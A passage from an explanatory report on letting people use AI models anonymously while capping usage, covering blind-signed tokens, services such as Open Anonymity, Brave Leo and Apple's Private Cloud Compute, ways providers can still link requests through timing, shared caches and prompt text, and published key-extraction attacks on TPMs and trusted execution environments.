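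Fixed tiers are already in commercial use without anonymity. One participant described a service that routes requests to 13 AI providers and charges in four tiers. Its users pay once and then sign each request with the same digital wallet, so the service can link all of a user's requests. The participant thought this was acceptable because users wanted the service to remember them between requests.

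### Does paid use need a cap at all?

A participant in the discussion questioned combining payment with rate limiting. If users pay for every request, a provider can add servers as demand grows, and heavy use only brings in more money. A free service does need a limit, and deposits could enforce it, because a spammer would need a very large number of identities and have to lock up money for each one. The participant suggested two separate protocols, one for payment and one for free services.

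Payment can replace a usage cap for a service that only wants to recover its costs. But companies with frontier models limit paying customers too, and Anthropic's lower limits for new customers are partly a defence against abuse. A customer who pays in full can still use the model for something harmful, so payment alone does not replace a cap meant to prevent abuse.

Other participants doubted that rate-limiting nullifiers work well for payment. Suppose a provider collects its money from the blockchain after every ten requests. After nine requests, a user could deliberately reuse a ticket to expose their own key, then claim back the deposit before the provider collects. One suggested remedy is to hold slashed deposits long enough for the provider to claim what it is owed.

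Anyone can see which blockchain address paid the deposit, and a currency exchange may know who owns that address. If a new user starts sending requests minutes after a deposit arrives, an observer can guess that this user made the deposit, especially when few others are making deposits. One participant proposed also hiding the deposit inside a zero-knowledge proof. Crapis and Buterin's scheme includes a second deposit that the provider can destroy if a user breaks its usage rules.

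A commenter replying in the same discussion assumed that the scheme's operator would forward requests to companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The company that owns the model would then not have to change anything, but the user's text would still reach a company they may not trust. The commenter still considered the scheme useful, because if the text and timing let that company link 80% of someone's requests, the other 20%, perhaps on a different subject, could remain anonymous.

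### Open Anonymity: a new key for every session

Ken Liu of Stanford University and Erik Chi of the University of Michigan run the Open Anonymity Project, which offers a chat program that anyone can try. In February 2026 they described their approach as "unlinkable inference" (inference means running a model to get an answer). The code is public for both the chat program, *oa-chat*, and the server that exchanges tickets for keys, *Open Anonymity Station*.

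1. The user's browser collects tickets, which an issuer signs blindly.
2. When the user starts a session, the browser sends tickets to a server called a station. The station checks the signatures without learning who the user is.
3. The station has an account with OpenRouter. It uses this account to create a temporary API key and gives the key to the browser.
4. The browser sends the user's prompts with that key, without passing them through the station.

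The station's operator therefore holds the account that pays for the model but does not see the prompts. OpenRouter and the company running the model see the prompts but have no name or permanent customer number to attach to them. The supply of tickets limits use because a user can exchange them for only so many keys, and every key expires.

In the Open Anonymity Project's design, the browser uses one key for a whole session, so OpenRouter can tell which requests belong to that session. The project's description of every request as unlinkable to every other is therefore accurate only when a session contains a single request. The shared key reveals little more than the conversation itself, since its requests can usually be linked by their content, unless the user changes the subject partway through.

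The temporary key also doesn't hide the IP address that the prompts come from. Users need some assurance that a station has not turned on logging in its OpenRouter account, so the project has a separate verifier. It runs in a TEE and uses the AI provider's own interfaces to check each station's privacy settings and whether the station owns the keys it hands out.

In Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren't Private (And How "Unlinkable Inference" Can Help)*, Liu distinguished two kinds of sensitive prompt. The first is sensitive mainly if others know who sent it, such as a question about where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, which many people could have asked. Unlinkable keys help with this kind. They don't help when the text itself reveals who the user is, as when someone uploads a CV and then holds an hour-long therapy session with the model.

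Liu and Chi's university was paying for the chat service at the time of that interview, and Liu expected they might have to start charging for it. Liu also said they were working with the Ethereum Foundation, which had its own proposal for an anonymous layer between users and AI models.

### Brave Leo: subscribers without a usage history

Leo is an AI assistant built into the Brave web browser. Its free version requires no account. Subscribers pay $14.99 a month for stronger models and higher rate limits, and may use Leo on up to five devices.

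Brave gives subscribers to its AI assistant, Leo, unlinkable tokens that prove they have paid. The payment system holds the subscriber's email address, and Leo receives a valid token, but Brave says it cannot connect the two. When Brave released Leo to all desktop users, it said that requests went through an anonymising server so that it could not match them to users' IP addresses.

Brave holds any account needed with the companies that make the models. It says it hosts all the models, including Anthropic's Claude, through its own infrastructure. Its servers handle the prompts, and it promises not to keep them after the model has answered. Users have to trust what Brave says about how it handles prompts, because the tokens hide subscribers' identities but not what they write.

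Brave's tokens prove that someone has a subscription, but not that they have requests left. Brave promises higher rate limits on its help page without explaining there how it counts requests from people it cannot identify. Leo therefore shows that a company can sell AI use anonymously to ordinary consumers, but it is weaker evidence that an anonymous cap works.

Pham and colleagues list several other services that hide users from AI companies, including Duck.ai, Venice and PayPerQ, and compare them to virtual private networks for prompts. These services work with almost any model and support features like web search, which are hard to support with stronger cryptographic methods that hide the prompt itself. But users have to trust the service with their prompts, without formal proof that it handles them properly.

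### Tokens sold by the AI provider itself

An AI company could remove the intermediary by selling blind tokens to its own customers. Researchers have proposed doing this with partially blind signatures, which let the signer add an expiry date or a price that an ordinary blind signature can't include. A partially blind signature covers a public part that the signer and the user agree on and a message that only the user sees.

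For an AI service, the public part of a token might state the month it is valid, and the hidden part would be a random serial number. The user would buy tokens through an ordinary account and spend one per request without giving account details, as in Privacy Pass. The provider would also check the token's date. Unfinished drafts that let Privacy Pass tokens carry public information serve a similar purpose.

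The user would not need anyone else's account, and only the provider would see the prompt. The number of tokens sold would limit use. But if each token is worth a fixed amount of use, the provider again has to choose between price classes and some way of giving change. The public part of a token must also be the same for many people, because an unusual amount or an exact time of purchase would identify the buyer.

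### Apple: counting tokens without seeing requests

Apple runs the largest known system of this kind. Its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, handle simple tasks on the device and send harder ones, such as summarising an email, to servers Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examines how the system checks and limits requests.

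1. The device shows Apple's Identity Service that it may use the system. It receives a blind-signed Token Granting Token (TGT), which is specific to one user and one device.
2. The device sends the TGT to a separate Token Granting Service. The message travels through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address. The service returns a batch of One-Time Tokens (OTTs), also blind-signed.
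3. The device sends each request with one OTT. A gateway checks the OTT and passes the encrypted request to a server that runs the model.

Apple needs both kinds of token because the TGT lasts for days and would act as a pseudonym if the device showed it openly with every request. The Token Granting Service can recognise a returning TGT and count the OTTs it has issued for it, but it never receives a prompt. The gateway checks each request using a new OTT instead of the TGT.

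*Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a device keeps about 50 OTTs in reserve, which expire after about 12 hours. In the paper's tests, each user could consume several million tokens a day, presumably text tokens, before the service stopped issuing OTTs until about the next day. The Token Granting Service has no access to the length of requests, so it probably limits the number of OTTs, and the text-token figure follows from that limit.

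This simple count works partly because Apple controls what people can ask. Its features perform specific tasks, such as writing summaries and suggesting replies, and the service has no general chat or public API. The computation each request needs therefore varies less than it would for a developer's agent.

The limit has been less strict in practice than designed. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's gateway accepted some OTTs two to five times, so a user could have made up to five times as many requests as their tokens should have allowed. Zhou and colleagues found that tokens stolen from one Mac worked on another and that the thief's requests counted against the owner's allowance, so someone who had used up their own allowance could use another person's. Apple confirmed the problem and changed the system in macOS 26.2.

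Unlinkability from the server that runs the model depends on that server's hardware and software as well as on the blind signatures. Each request contains an encrypted TGT, which the server decrypts along with the prompt. Dittmar and colleagues also found that the server receives enough information to tell which OTTs came from which TGT. If it kept this information, it could link a user's requests for as long as the TGT lasted. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the system must make user data unavailable to everyone except the user, including Apple's staff, and the servers must keep nothing after returning an answer.

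Users need no outside account, because Apple provides the models itself. It developed the newest ones with technology from Google's Gemini models, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some of the work will run in Google's data centres.

### Do frontier labs accept anonymous credentials?

Google's Private AI Compute, which gives features on its phones access to larger models in the cloud, comes closest to metering use without accounts. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the system uses anonymous tokens to keep user authorization separate from running the model. Requests also pass through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's IP address. The security firm NCC Group (2025) examined the relay in an outside assessment.

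The examples in Google's *Private AI Compute* are features of its Pixel phones: Magic Cue, which makes suggestions, and the Recorder app, which summarises transcripts. Like Apple, Google controls both the device and the kinds of request. Google's API for developers still counts use by project.

| System | Whose account pays for the model | Who handles readable prompts | What limits use |
|---|---|---|---|
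| Open Anonymity | The station operator's, at OpenRouter | OpenRouter and the company running the model | Blind-signed tickets and keys that expire |
| Brave Leo | Brave's, where a model needs one | Brave's servers | Rate limits, higher for holders of subscription tokens |
| Partially blind tokens (proposal) | None beyond the user's own purchase | The AI provider | The number of tokens sold |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | None, as Apple provides the models | The server that runs the model | A daily limit on new tokens |
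| Google Private AI Compute | None, as Google provides the models | Google's protected servers | Anonymous tokens control access |

No frontier lab is known to accept anonymous credentials for its general API. Pham and colleagues treat OpenAI and Anthropic as allowing only authenticated access, so people who want to use their models anonymously depend on an intermediary with an account. The AI company limits the intermediary as a single customer, and the intermediary has to divide that allowance among people neither can identify. OpenAI's November 2026 requirement that services get approval before passing on direct access to its models may determine which intermediaries can operate.

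## What the provider can still link

An anonymous credential hides which customer is presenting it, but it doesn't hide the request it accompanies. If the hospital pharmacist asks about a child's seizures using an ARC credential, the credential's tag and proof reveal nothing about the sender. But the provider also receives an IP address, an arrival time and the question itself, and it can use all of these to link the request to others.

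The IETF's "Privacy Pass Architecture" lists three ways to split users into smaller groups without breaking the cryptography: metadata from issuance, inconsistent issuer keys, and side channels (information leaked by how a system runs).

### Network addresses and payment records

Sharing one internet address with a network's other customers gives a user only limited protection. The IETF (2026) minutes of a July meeting on privacy research record a warning about content delivery networks, the companies whose servers handle requests for many websites. One such network handles 33% of traffic, and these companies can link requests from the same source over long periods, even behind shared addresses.

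A relay hides the user's address from the provider, but the relay's operator knows who is connecting and when, so the operator has to be independent of the provider. Tor divides this knowledge among several servers but adds a delay, which was up to a few seconds in the browser system described earlier.

Payment also leaves a record. A provider that sells blind tokens knows who bought them, and outsiders can also see a deposit on a public blockchain. Besides giving the timing clue already described, the deposit shows that someone uses a private AI service even before they send their first query, as a participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal pointed out.

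### Timing between issuance and use

The IETF's *Privacy Pass Architecture* (2023), an earlier draft, lists the time of attestation among the information a user's visit to the attester leaves behind. If the user's software spends a token as soon as it collects it, the provider can compare the two times.

If a million people each collect tokens once a day, at times spread evenly over the day, about 700 collect them in any given minute. If the software always spends its first token within a minute of collecting it, the first request has an anonymity set of about 700 instead of a million. For a service with 10,000 users, the set is about seven.

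Collecting tokens well before they are needed prevents the provider from linking issuance to use by timing. But the user must then hold unspent tokens, which can be stolen or may expire. ARC avoids most of the timing problem because one credential lasts for many quota windows, whereas each renewal of a period-bound ACT credential gives the issuer a new issuance time to compare with later use.

### Length and latency

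The former Hugging Face engineer who found the linkable refund total also noted that a model's server can measure the length of each answer, the delay before its first word, and the total time taken. Some servers speed up generation by having a small model draft text for the large one to check, and the share of drafts accepted varies with the subject. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, the engineer argued that simple statistical grouping of these measurements would link many requests from the same user. The engineer supported this with an analogy to Tor, where researchers matched traffic entering and leaving the network with about 96% accuracy, but gave no such measurement for AI requests.

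A provider that can read the prompts learns little more from their length and timing. Length and timing are more useful to someone watching the network, or to a provider whose hardware hides the text from its own staff. The engineer's fixed length classes would make requests in the same class look nearly alike if answers were padded to the full length, but users would pay for the unused capacity.

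### Shared caches

Many AI providers save the intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt. A later request that begins with the same text then costs less and usually starts faster. According to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input to its GPT-5 models. But if two customers share a cache, one may be able to tell that the other recently sent a particular text.

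vLLM, a widely used program for running models, had such a flaw. The engineer in the Crapis and Buterin discussion reported that timing could show whether two requests shared an opening of only eight text tokens. It did so with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw. How much a cache leaks also depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware, as *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports.

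The large providers keep different customers' caches separate, but an intermediary can undo this. In late 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, and found no sign of cache sharing between accounts that accessed the providers directly. All three showed some sharing between accounts on OpenRouter, which by default forwards its customers' requests under its own account. Groq reported cached text in every test across accounts, and OpenAI did in 4.8% of them. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys, but those keys identify them to the provider.

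In a larger study the following year, *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) still found sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings they tested, which carried about a third of the traffic in their sample. On one route, they recovered eight consecutive pieces of a secret text they had planted. A match can confirm that some customer of the intermediary is using a confidential document or set of instructions, but it does not identify the customer. Open Anonymity's users also reach OpenRouter, through temporary keys, so they may be exposed to the same leak, although neither study tested Open Anonymity.

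The intermediary could buy a separate cache domain from the provider for each customer, but too few are available. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account, and allows 100 workspaces per organisation. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend that the intermediary label each customer's requests so that the provider can divide the cache by customer. They estimate the extra cost at 1.7% to 2.5% if customers can still share public prompt openings, such as the standard instructions of a coding tool.

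This remedy creates a new problem for an anonymous service, because a permanent label for each customer is a pseudonym that links their sessions. A fresh label for each session would avoid this, but users would lose the savings from repeating their own private text in a later session.

### The text itself

The prompt is the hardest channel to close because the model has to process it. In their September 2026 study of prompt anonymity, Pham and colleagues tested how well a provider could recognise people from their prompts alone. They assumed that everyone switches to an anonymous service on the same day and that the provider keeps earlier conversations linked to users' names.

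The researchers sorted real conversations by date and treated the latest quarter as anonymous. Only some authors in that quarter also appeared in the earlier data, so the provider had to decide whether it knew an author before it could name one. This open-set test is harder than picking the author from a complete list.

WildChat, the larger collection, contains conversations with OpenAI's models, and the researchers told its users apart by a scrambled IP address and two browser settings. SWE-Chat contains programmers' sessions with coding agents. Detectable personal information had been removed from both, and the researchers also removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the coding data. They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its content, to measure how similar the conversations were.

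| | Coding agents (SWE-Chat) | General chat (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,989 | 172,509 |
| Users | 146 | 25,357 |
| Median words the user wrote per conversation | 58 | 45 |
| Test users with a known history | About 30 | About 500 to 1,500 |
| Known users correctly matched at least once | About 50% to 75% | Up to about 10% |
| The same, by random guessing | At most 5% | At most 1% |
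| Score for grouping conversations by author | About 0.45 to 0.6 | About 0.4 to 0.5 |

The matching rates apply when the provider wrongly recognises 10% of strangers, attributing at least one of their conversations to somebody it knows. The effect of these errors depends on how many of the service's users the provider already knows. Suppose 10,000 people use an anonymous chat service and the provider has a history for 1,000 of them. At the rates for general chat, it would correctly identify up to 100 people and misidentify 900 strangers. With histories for 9,000, it would correctly identify up to 900 and misidentify 100 strangers. In both cases it would also confuse some known users with each other. Requiring stronger matches would reduce the errors, but the provider would also identify fewer people.

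The coding result is more alarming but less certain. With only about 30 known users, one person changes the rate by more than three percentage points, and a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about a third and two thirds. The provider in the study also had at most 146 candidates, whereas a real one may have millions. Programmers may be easier to recognise because they return to the same project, but the coding data also had nearly four times as many conversations per user. The study cannot show how much each of these contributes to the difference from general chat.

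Matching became less accurate as the named history grew older, but stayed well above chance. A longer history did not reliably help because it also added candidates. Longer conversations were generally easier to match.

A provider can also group anonymous conversations by author without naming anyone, which could help it detect abuse but also profile users. For each conversation, the BCubed F score in the table combines the share of its group that comes from the same author with the share of that author's conversations that are in the group. A perfect grouping scores 1, and the simple baselines scored about 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.5, many groups mix authors or leave out some of an author's conversations. But if one conversation in a group reveals its author, as the pharmacist's complaint might, the provider has reason to suspect that the same person wrote the rest.

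### Rewriting prompts

Rewriting the prompts barely changed how many people the provider could match. Pham and colleagues tried Open Anonymity's scrubber, which replaces names with placeholders and removes stylistic habits, and StyleRemix, which rewrites text in a uniform style. Adding a misleading final message to each conversation reduced the grouping scores the most, but a provider that looked for such messages could probably get around it.

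One reason is that the study counts a person as matched if a single conversation gives them away, so a defence has to work for every conversation. Another is that a rewritten prompt still has to ask the same question, so a programmer's prompts still describe the program they are working on even after their tone is changed.

The scrubber preserved most of the meaning, averaging about 4.8 out of 5 when a language model compared the versions. StyleRemix averaged about 4.5 for coding and 4.2 for general chat. A method with a mathematical privacy guarantee, which randomised the text word by word, averaged 1.6 for coding. It made the conversations unintelligible, but the provider could still match about 40% to 50% of the known programmers.

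The provider could also use text from outside its own chat records. At the July IETF meeting, Simon Lermen presented experiments in which AI agents started from LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's anonymous accounts on Hacker News and Reddit. The agents found 54% of these accounts at a setting where 90% of their matches were correct. From redacted interview transcripts, they identified only 9 of 125 people. People who publish under their own names may be even easier to recognise. The writer Kelsey Piper reported that the model Opus 4.7 could identify Piper's writing from short snippets, according to *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (jefftk, 2026).

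### Small anonymity sets and personal keys

A distinctive cap can expose a sender even when the request's text reveals nothing. If only three customers have a cap of 50,000 requests a day, a provider that can see the cap can narrow the sender down to those three. Hiding the tier inside the credential, as Schlesinger proposed for ACT, would avoid this.

Each visible yes-or-no fact can halve the set of users who might have sent a request. With b such facts, n users fall into as many as 2ᵇ groups, averaging n/2ᵇ users each. Ten facts could divide a million users into groups of about 1,000, and twenty could single out nearly everyone. Facts that users cannot see shrink the groups in the same way. In *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic*, Kutyłowski and Sobolewski describe proposed tokens that contain one hidden bit, which an issuer could use to flag risky users. They warn that more bits would mean less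 anonymity.

An issuer could also identify people through its keys. If it gives the pharmacist's software a public key that nobody else receives, the blinding still works, but the finished token is valid only under that key, so spending it identifies the pharmacist. *Key Consistency and Discovery* (Davidson, 2022) therefore makes privacy conditional on users receiving a key that many, if not all, others also receive.

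Users need a way to check this without trusting the issuer. One answer is key transparency, which requires an operator to publish keys in a log that it can add to but not alter. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2024) describes such a log for people's own keys in messaging and similar services, and an issuer's keys could be published the same way. An operator that shows some users a different log must keep the two versions separate permanently, and users can detect the difference by using another channel to compare what they see.

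A shared log doesn't prevent linking if it can hold any number of keys, because the issuer could publish a million and give each user a different one. An unlimited list makes the check meaningless, according to an IETF draft on checking issuer keys. The user's software must therefore accept only a few current keys. This limits how often an issuer can change keys to make tokens expire, because users are split between the old and new keys while both are valid.

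### Client software that works against its user

All these schemes assume that the user's own software follows the protocol. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski proved that a subverted client could secretly pass information to the issuer, allowing it to link a token to the user who obtained it. This applies to all three of the main variants they studied: tokens based on blind RSA, tokens based on a VOPRF, and ARC.

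Nobody else could distinguish the subverted version from an honest one by looking at the protocol's messages, not even an auditor who held all the issuer's official private keys. The result does not break Privacy Pass for someone with honest software, and it is not evidence that any company has done this. It matters most where the same company supplies both the issuer and a closed-source client, or where the cryptography runs inside a sealed chip (subverted TPMs raise a similar concern). Open-source software helps, unless the operating system beneath it is also subverted.

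For blind RSA, the researchers designed a watchdog, a separate program that destroys the hidden information by re-randomising the client's messages before they leave the device. An issuer can block the watchdog by requiring an encrypted connection directly to the client. For VOPRF tokens and ARC, the researchers showed that no such watchdog can work unnoticed, because any change that removed the hidden information would also invalidate the tokens.

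### Hiding traffic with a mixing network

A relay hides a user's address but passes messages on almost immediately, so someone who watches both sides can match them by time. A mixing network, or mixnet, sends each message through several servers that hold it for random periods, and users' devices constantly send dummy messages that look the same. Liao (2025), in *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference*, applies this to AI models in a design called funion:

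1. The user's software stores the encrypted prompt in the network under a random-looking label.
2. It sends a computing server the means to read that prompt and to store an answer somewhere else.
3. The server fetches the prompt, runs the model and stores the answer.
4. The user's software collects the answer.

All of these messages travel through the mixnet. The user also chooses a time limit from a public list, and the server releases the answer only when that limit is reached, even if the model finishes earlier. An observer therefore learns only the chosen limit and whether the model finished within it.

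Liao estimates that the five round trips add about 9 seconds, so a short answer would take 13 seconds instead of 4, and a long one 47.6 instead of 38.6. The dummy traffic would use about 6.7 GB per user per day, even if the user sent no requests. Each user could send about 50 requests a minute within that traffic, which is more than enough for a person but not for a busy program. One client in the workload data Liao consulted sent about 150 requests a second.

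These figures are calculations for a model with 70 billion parameters, because nobody had deployed funion. Faster servers would not remove the design's other limits. Someone who controlled both a user's entry point and the storage servers could compare activity at both over many days and gradually work out which stored data belonged to which user. The computing server also reads the full prompt, so a mixnet offers no protection against the matching that Pham and colleagues studied.

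Confidential computing hides prompts from the provider by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), but users can have this protection only if the provider offers it. Pham and colleagues consider such systems, and cryptographic methods that keep prompts encrypted throughout, either too expensive for normal use or restricted to certain models and providers. With a TEE, users also have to trust the hardware instead of the provider's promises, and the length and timing of their requests may still be visible outside it.

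### Are payment and content separate layers?

Critics of Crapis and Buterin's proposal argued that there was little point in hiding payments because a long-term user's prompts would reveal who they were. A supporter replied that payment privacy is a separate layer, protected by anonymous credentials, while trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect the content of prompts. The supporter added that people don't reject encrypted web connections just because websites can still recognise browsers by other means.

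The reply is right that a credential scheme can be worth building without solving authorship analysis, since careful wording wouldn't protect a user whose account name was on every request. But the user's privacy depends on the text as well as the credential. Another participant, whose company routes AI requests, thought that answer lengths, timing and prompt structure could identify a user better than the wallet address that the credential conceals.

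An account log links every request to its customer with certainty and without extra work, while text matching is a guess that has to succeed separately for each person. In the general chat data, text matching missed about 90% of known users. Even when it finds a user, it may leave some of their conversations unlinked, which is why Buterin expected an imperfect system to help.

That 90% probably overstates anonymity, because Pham and colleagues assumed an honest proxy that removed addresses and timing. A provider that could combine those clues with the text might do better, though they did not measure how much. Someone who asks short, unrelated questions through a relay gains a good deal from an unlinkable credential, and much more than a programmer whose agent works on the same project every day. Such agents are also among the users most likely to need a large quota.

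## Where trust in the hardware fails

Even if a user's prompts reveal nothing about them, their anonymity depends on certain keys staying secret. Researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from the kinds of chips and TEEs that some anonymous quotas rely on. Some of these leaks would hardly affect a capped service, but others would remove the cap or let the provider sort its recorded requests by user.

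### Which part protects whom

Scrappy and CACTI use the user's hardware to protect the provider. Scrappy's provider relies on each enrolled key coming from a different genuine chip. CACTI's provider also relies on the user's TEE to count correctly. STAR uses the provider's TEE to protect the user's privacy. All three depend on manufacturers, whose signatures distinguish real hardware from software that imitates it. ARC, ACT and blind-signed tokens need no special hardware, but they have some of the same problems if the attester checks a chip to decide who may enrol.

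An attestation from Intel's SGX certifies that a program is running in an enclave, SGX's name for a protected area, but it doesn't show how many copies are running. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) explains that the attestation is a signature over a hash of the program and the identity of its developer. Both are the same for every copy, so a service that relies on a count inside an enclave must also make sure that nobody can start a second copy with its count at zero.

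### What each leaked key is worth

The last column of this table assumes that the thief also has the provider's logs.

| Key that leaks | Requests the thief gains | What the thief can learn |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's signing secret, in a scheme with tags | None beyond the owner's allowance | Which requests came from the owner |
| One chip's endorsement key | One allowance, if the owner has not enrolled yet | Nothing |
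| An attestation key that many devices share | One allowance for each invented device, until the issuer rejects the key | Nothing |
| A manufacturer's certifying key | The same | Nothing |
| A DAA issuer's private key | Unlimited | Nothing |
| The signing key of a user's TEE that keeps the count, as in CACTI | Unlimited | Which requests came from the owner |
| The private keys of the provider's TEE, as in STAR | Unlimited | Which requests came from each user |

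Suppose the cap is 100 requests a day and someone copies one chip's signing secret to 1,000 computers. In a scheme with tags, all the copies produce the same 100 tags, so the thief and the owner can make only 100 requests a day between them. In CACTI, which has no tags, the cap would no longer apply to any of the 1,000 computers.

This is why Akama and colleagues say that Scrappy's limit does not depend on the security of the user's device. They treat the chip as a "source of uniqueness", which only has to differ from every other chip. The claim holds for one stolen key, but a thief could collect endorsement keys from many chips before their owners enrol, for example during shipping. The issuer would refuse any owner who later tried to enrol, which would alert them, but owners who never tried would not find out. With 10,000 of those owners' keys, the thief could make a million requests a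 day.

Malware can use up a victim's allowance without extracting anything from the chip, by having it sign the attacker's requests. Akama and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm each signature through a button or screen wired directly to the security hardware, but they expect frequent prompts to tire people. Confirming every request would be impractical for an agent that sends hundreds of them.

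Shared keys are more dangerous. Makers of security tokens for logging in to websites give many tokens the same attestation key, so that the key cannot identify anyone. If the key leaks, a thief can invent tokens and enrol each one. The issuer can stop this only by rejecting the key, which also shuts out every honest user whose token contains it. The phone version of Scrappy appears to have the same weakness, as described earlier.

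A leaked issuer key is even worse, because the thief can make credentials without presenting any device. A dishonest issuer could also give one chip many credentials. Akama and colleagues expect services to stop accepting such an issuer once someone reports it, so a rational issuer would not cheat. But this penalty also falls on the issuer's honest users, who would all need new credentials. Users' requests would still be unlinkable, because DAA's designers assumed that the issuer might be hostile.

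In STAR, a single leak defeats both the cap and users' privacy because the provider's TEE holds both the key that authenticates credentials and the key that decrypts requests. STAR spreads its work over several servers, which share these keys after checking each other's attestations, so compromising one server exposes both keys.

### What researchers have extracted

Official security certification has not prevented these failures. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a flaw in how Infineon chips generated RSA keys. Anyone with a public key from one of these chips could compute the private key without access to the device. The affected products included TPMs and certified devices. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought there might be 100 to 1,000 times as many. Elliptic-curve keys from the same chips were sound, so the flaw would not have exposed a DAA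 secret on an elliptic curve, but it could still have exposed an RSA key used to show that the device was genuine.

Two years later, *TPM-FAIL* came closer to DAA itself. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues recovered ordinary signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from an STMicroelectronics chip. They also found a leak involving the 256-bit curve that TPMs use for DAA, although the keys they recovered were not DAA secrets. One of their attacks worked over a local network. The STMicroelectronics chip's certification tests were supposed to cover this kind of leak. Tenable's *CVE-2019-16863* identifies the chip as the ST33TPHF2ESPI, the model Akama and colleagues later used in their Scrappy prototype.

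TEEs have a longer record of failure. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted the EPID keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. They used these keys to convince a remote party that a program was running in a genuine enclave when it was running outside one, under their full control. *SGAxe* describes a later attack that also obtained the attestation key, and quotes Intel's position that SGX does not defend against side-channel attacks and that enclave developers are responsible for preventing them.

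WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on server TEEs published in 2025, all require physical access to the server. The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say that a stolen attestation key lets an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while reading the data inside. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, reports that the attack leaves no trace. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from an Intel server that counted as fully up to date.

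TEE.fail also compromised AI applications, including a chat interface for a language model. Chuang and colleagues ran programs on graphics processors with no TEE protection, yet still passed Nvidia's check for confidential computing. A person using the compromised interface could receive a valid attestation while the server's operator read every prompt.

| Attack | Hardware | What researchers obtained | Cost or time | Response |
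|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon chips made since 2012, including TPMs | Private RSA keys | $20,000 to $40,000 for each 2,048-bit key | Software updates |
| Foreshadow (2018) | Most Intel processors with SGX | Attestation keys and enclave contents | Needs only software | Processor and operating system updates |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip | Signing keys | Under two minutes for Intel's TPM | Intel updated its firmware, and STMicroelectronics its chip |
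| WireTap (2025) | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | SGX attestation keys | Up to $1,000, and 45 minutes for the key | Intel considers it out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory | Under €50 | Intel considers it out of scope, but newer processors offer some protection |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD protected machine | Under $1,000, and about three minutes | AMD plans no fix, and Intel cannot update the memory encryption |

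Most of the cost and time figures come from the researchers. WireTap's cost is from Keysight (2025), its time is from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and TEE.fail's time is from Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). According to the last source, TEE.fail's attacker must also control the server's operating system, which a server's owner normally does.

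### Why the manufacturers will not fix the 2025 attacks

Intel (2025) does not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because it never promised that the memory encryption they target would withstand someone with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for leaving TEE.fail unfixed. Both companies sell these processors to data centres, which control physical access to the machines.

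That reasoning applies much less to STAR's users than to a company that rents a server from a trustworthy cloud provider. If an AI provider runs STAR in its own building, the party that could benefit from linking requests also controls physical access to the server. Even if an independent company houses the server, KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff or a government's surveillance programme could gain access.

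Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some projects have begun to adopt. Users' software can check that a TEE is in a recognised cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Both defences help only if someone other than the AI provider controls the building. Chuang and colleagues expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel says no update can change how current processors encrypt memory.

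The 2025 attacks do not necessarily apply to a design like CACTI, which runs on users' own computers. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers encrypted memory more strongly. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel later weakened the encryption to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. But Foreshadow did affect personal computers, and a user trying to break a cap can attack their own machine for as long as they like.

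Even when an update exists, it may take months to take effect. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* found that computer makers took almost two months to release fixes for major SGX flaws, and sometimes much longer. Intel also gives manufacturers time before its attestation service rejects machines that lack a fix. After the disclosure of one serious flaw in August 2022, Intel planned to start rejecting unpatched machines in March 2023, then postponed this to November.

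Services may keep accepting unpatched machines even after a fix is released. The maker of the film-playing program PowerDVD did so because it could not expect customers to keep updating their computers' firmware. The researchers extracted attestation keys from an old PC that was still vulnerable to Foreshadow, and PowerDVD's service accepted them. An AI provider using CACTI would likewise have to choose between requiring every update, which would turn away honest users with outdated computers, and accepting old machines, which anyone could buy and use to remove the cap.

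### Why anonymity makes a leak harder to notice

When someone steals an ordinary API key, the customer sees a larger bill and the provider sees unusual use of one account. Unlinkable signatures give neither party such a record. Suppose a service that uses CACTI has a million users who send an average of 20 requests a day, and a thief uses one stolen key to send 200,000 in a day. If the service used accounts, the provider would see one account sending 10,000 times the average, but with CACTI it sees only a 1% rise in total traffic that day, from 20 million requests to 20.2 million.

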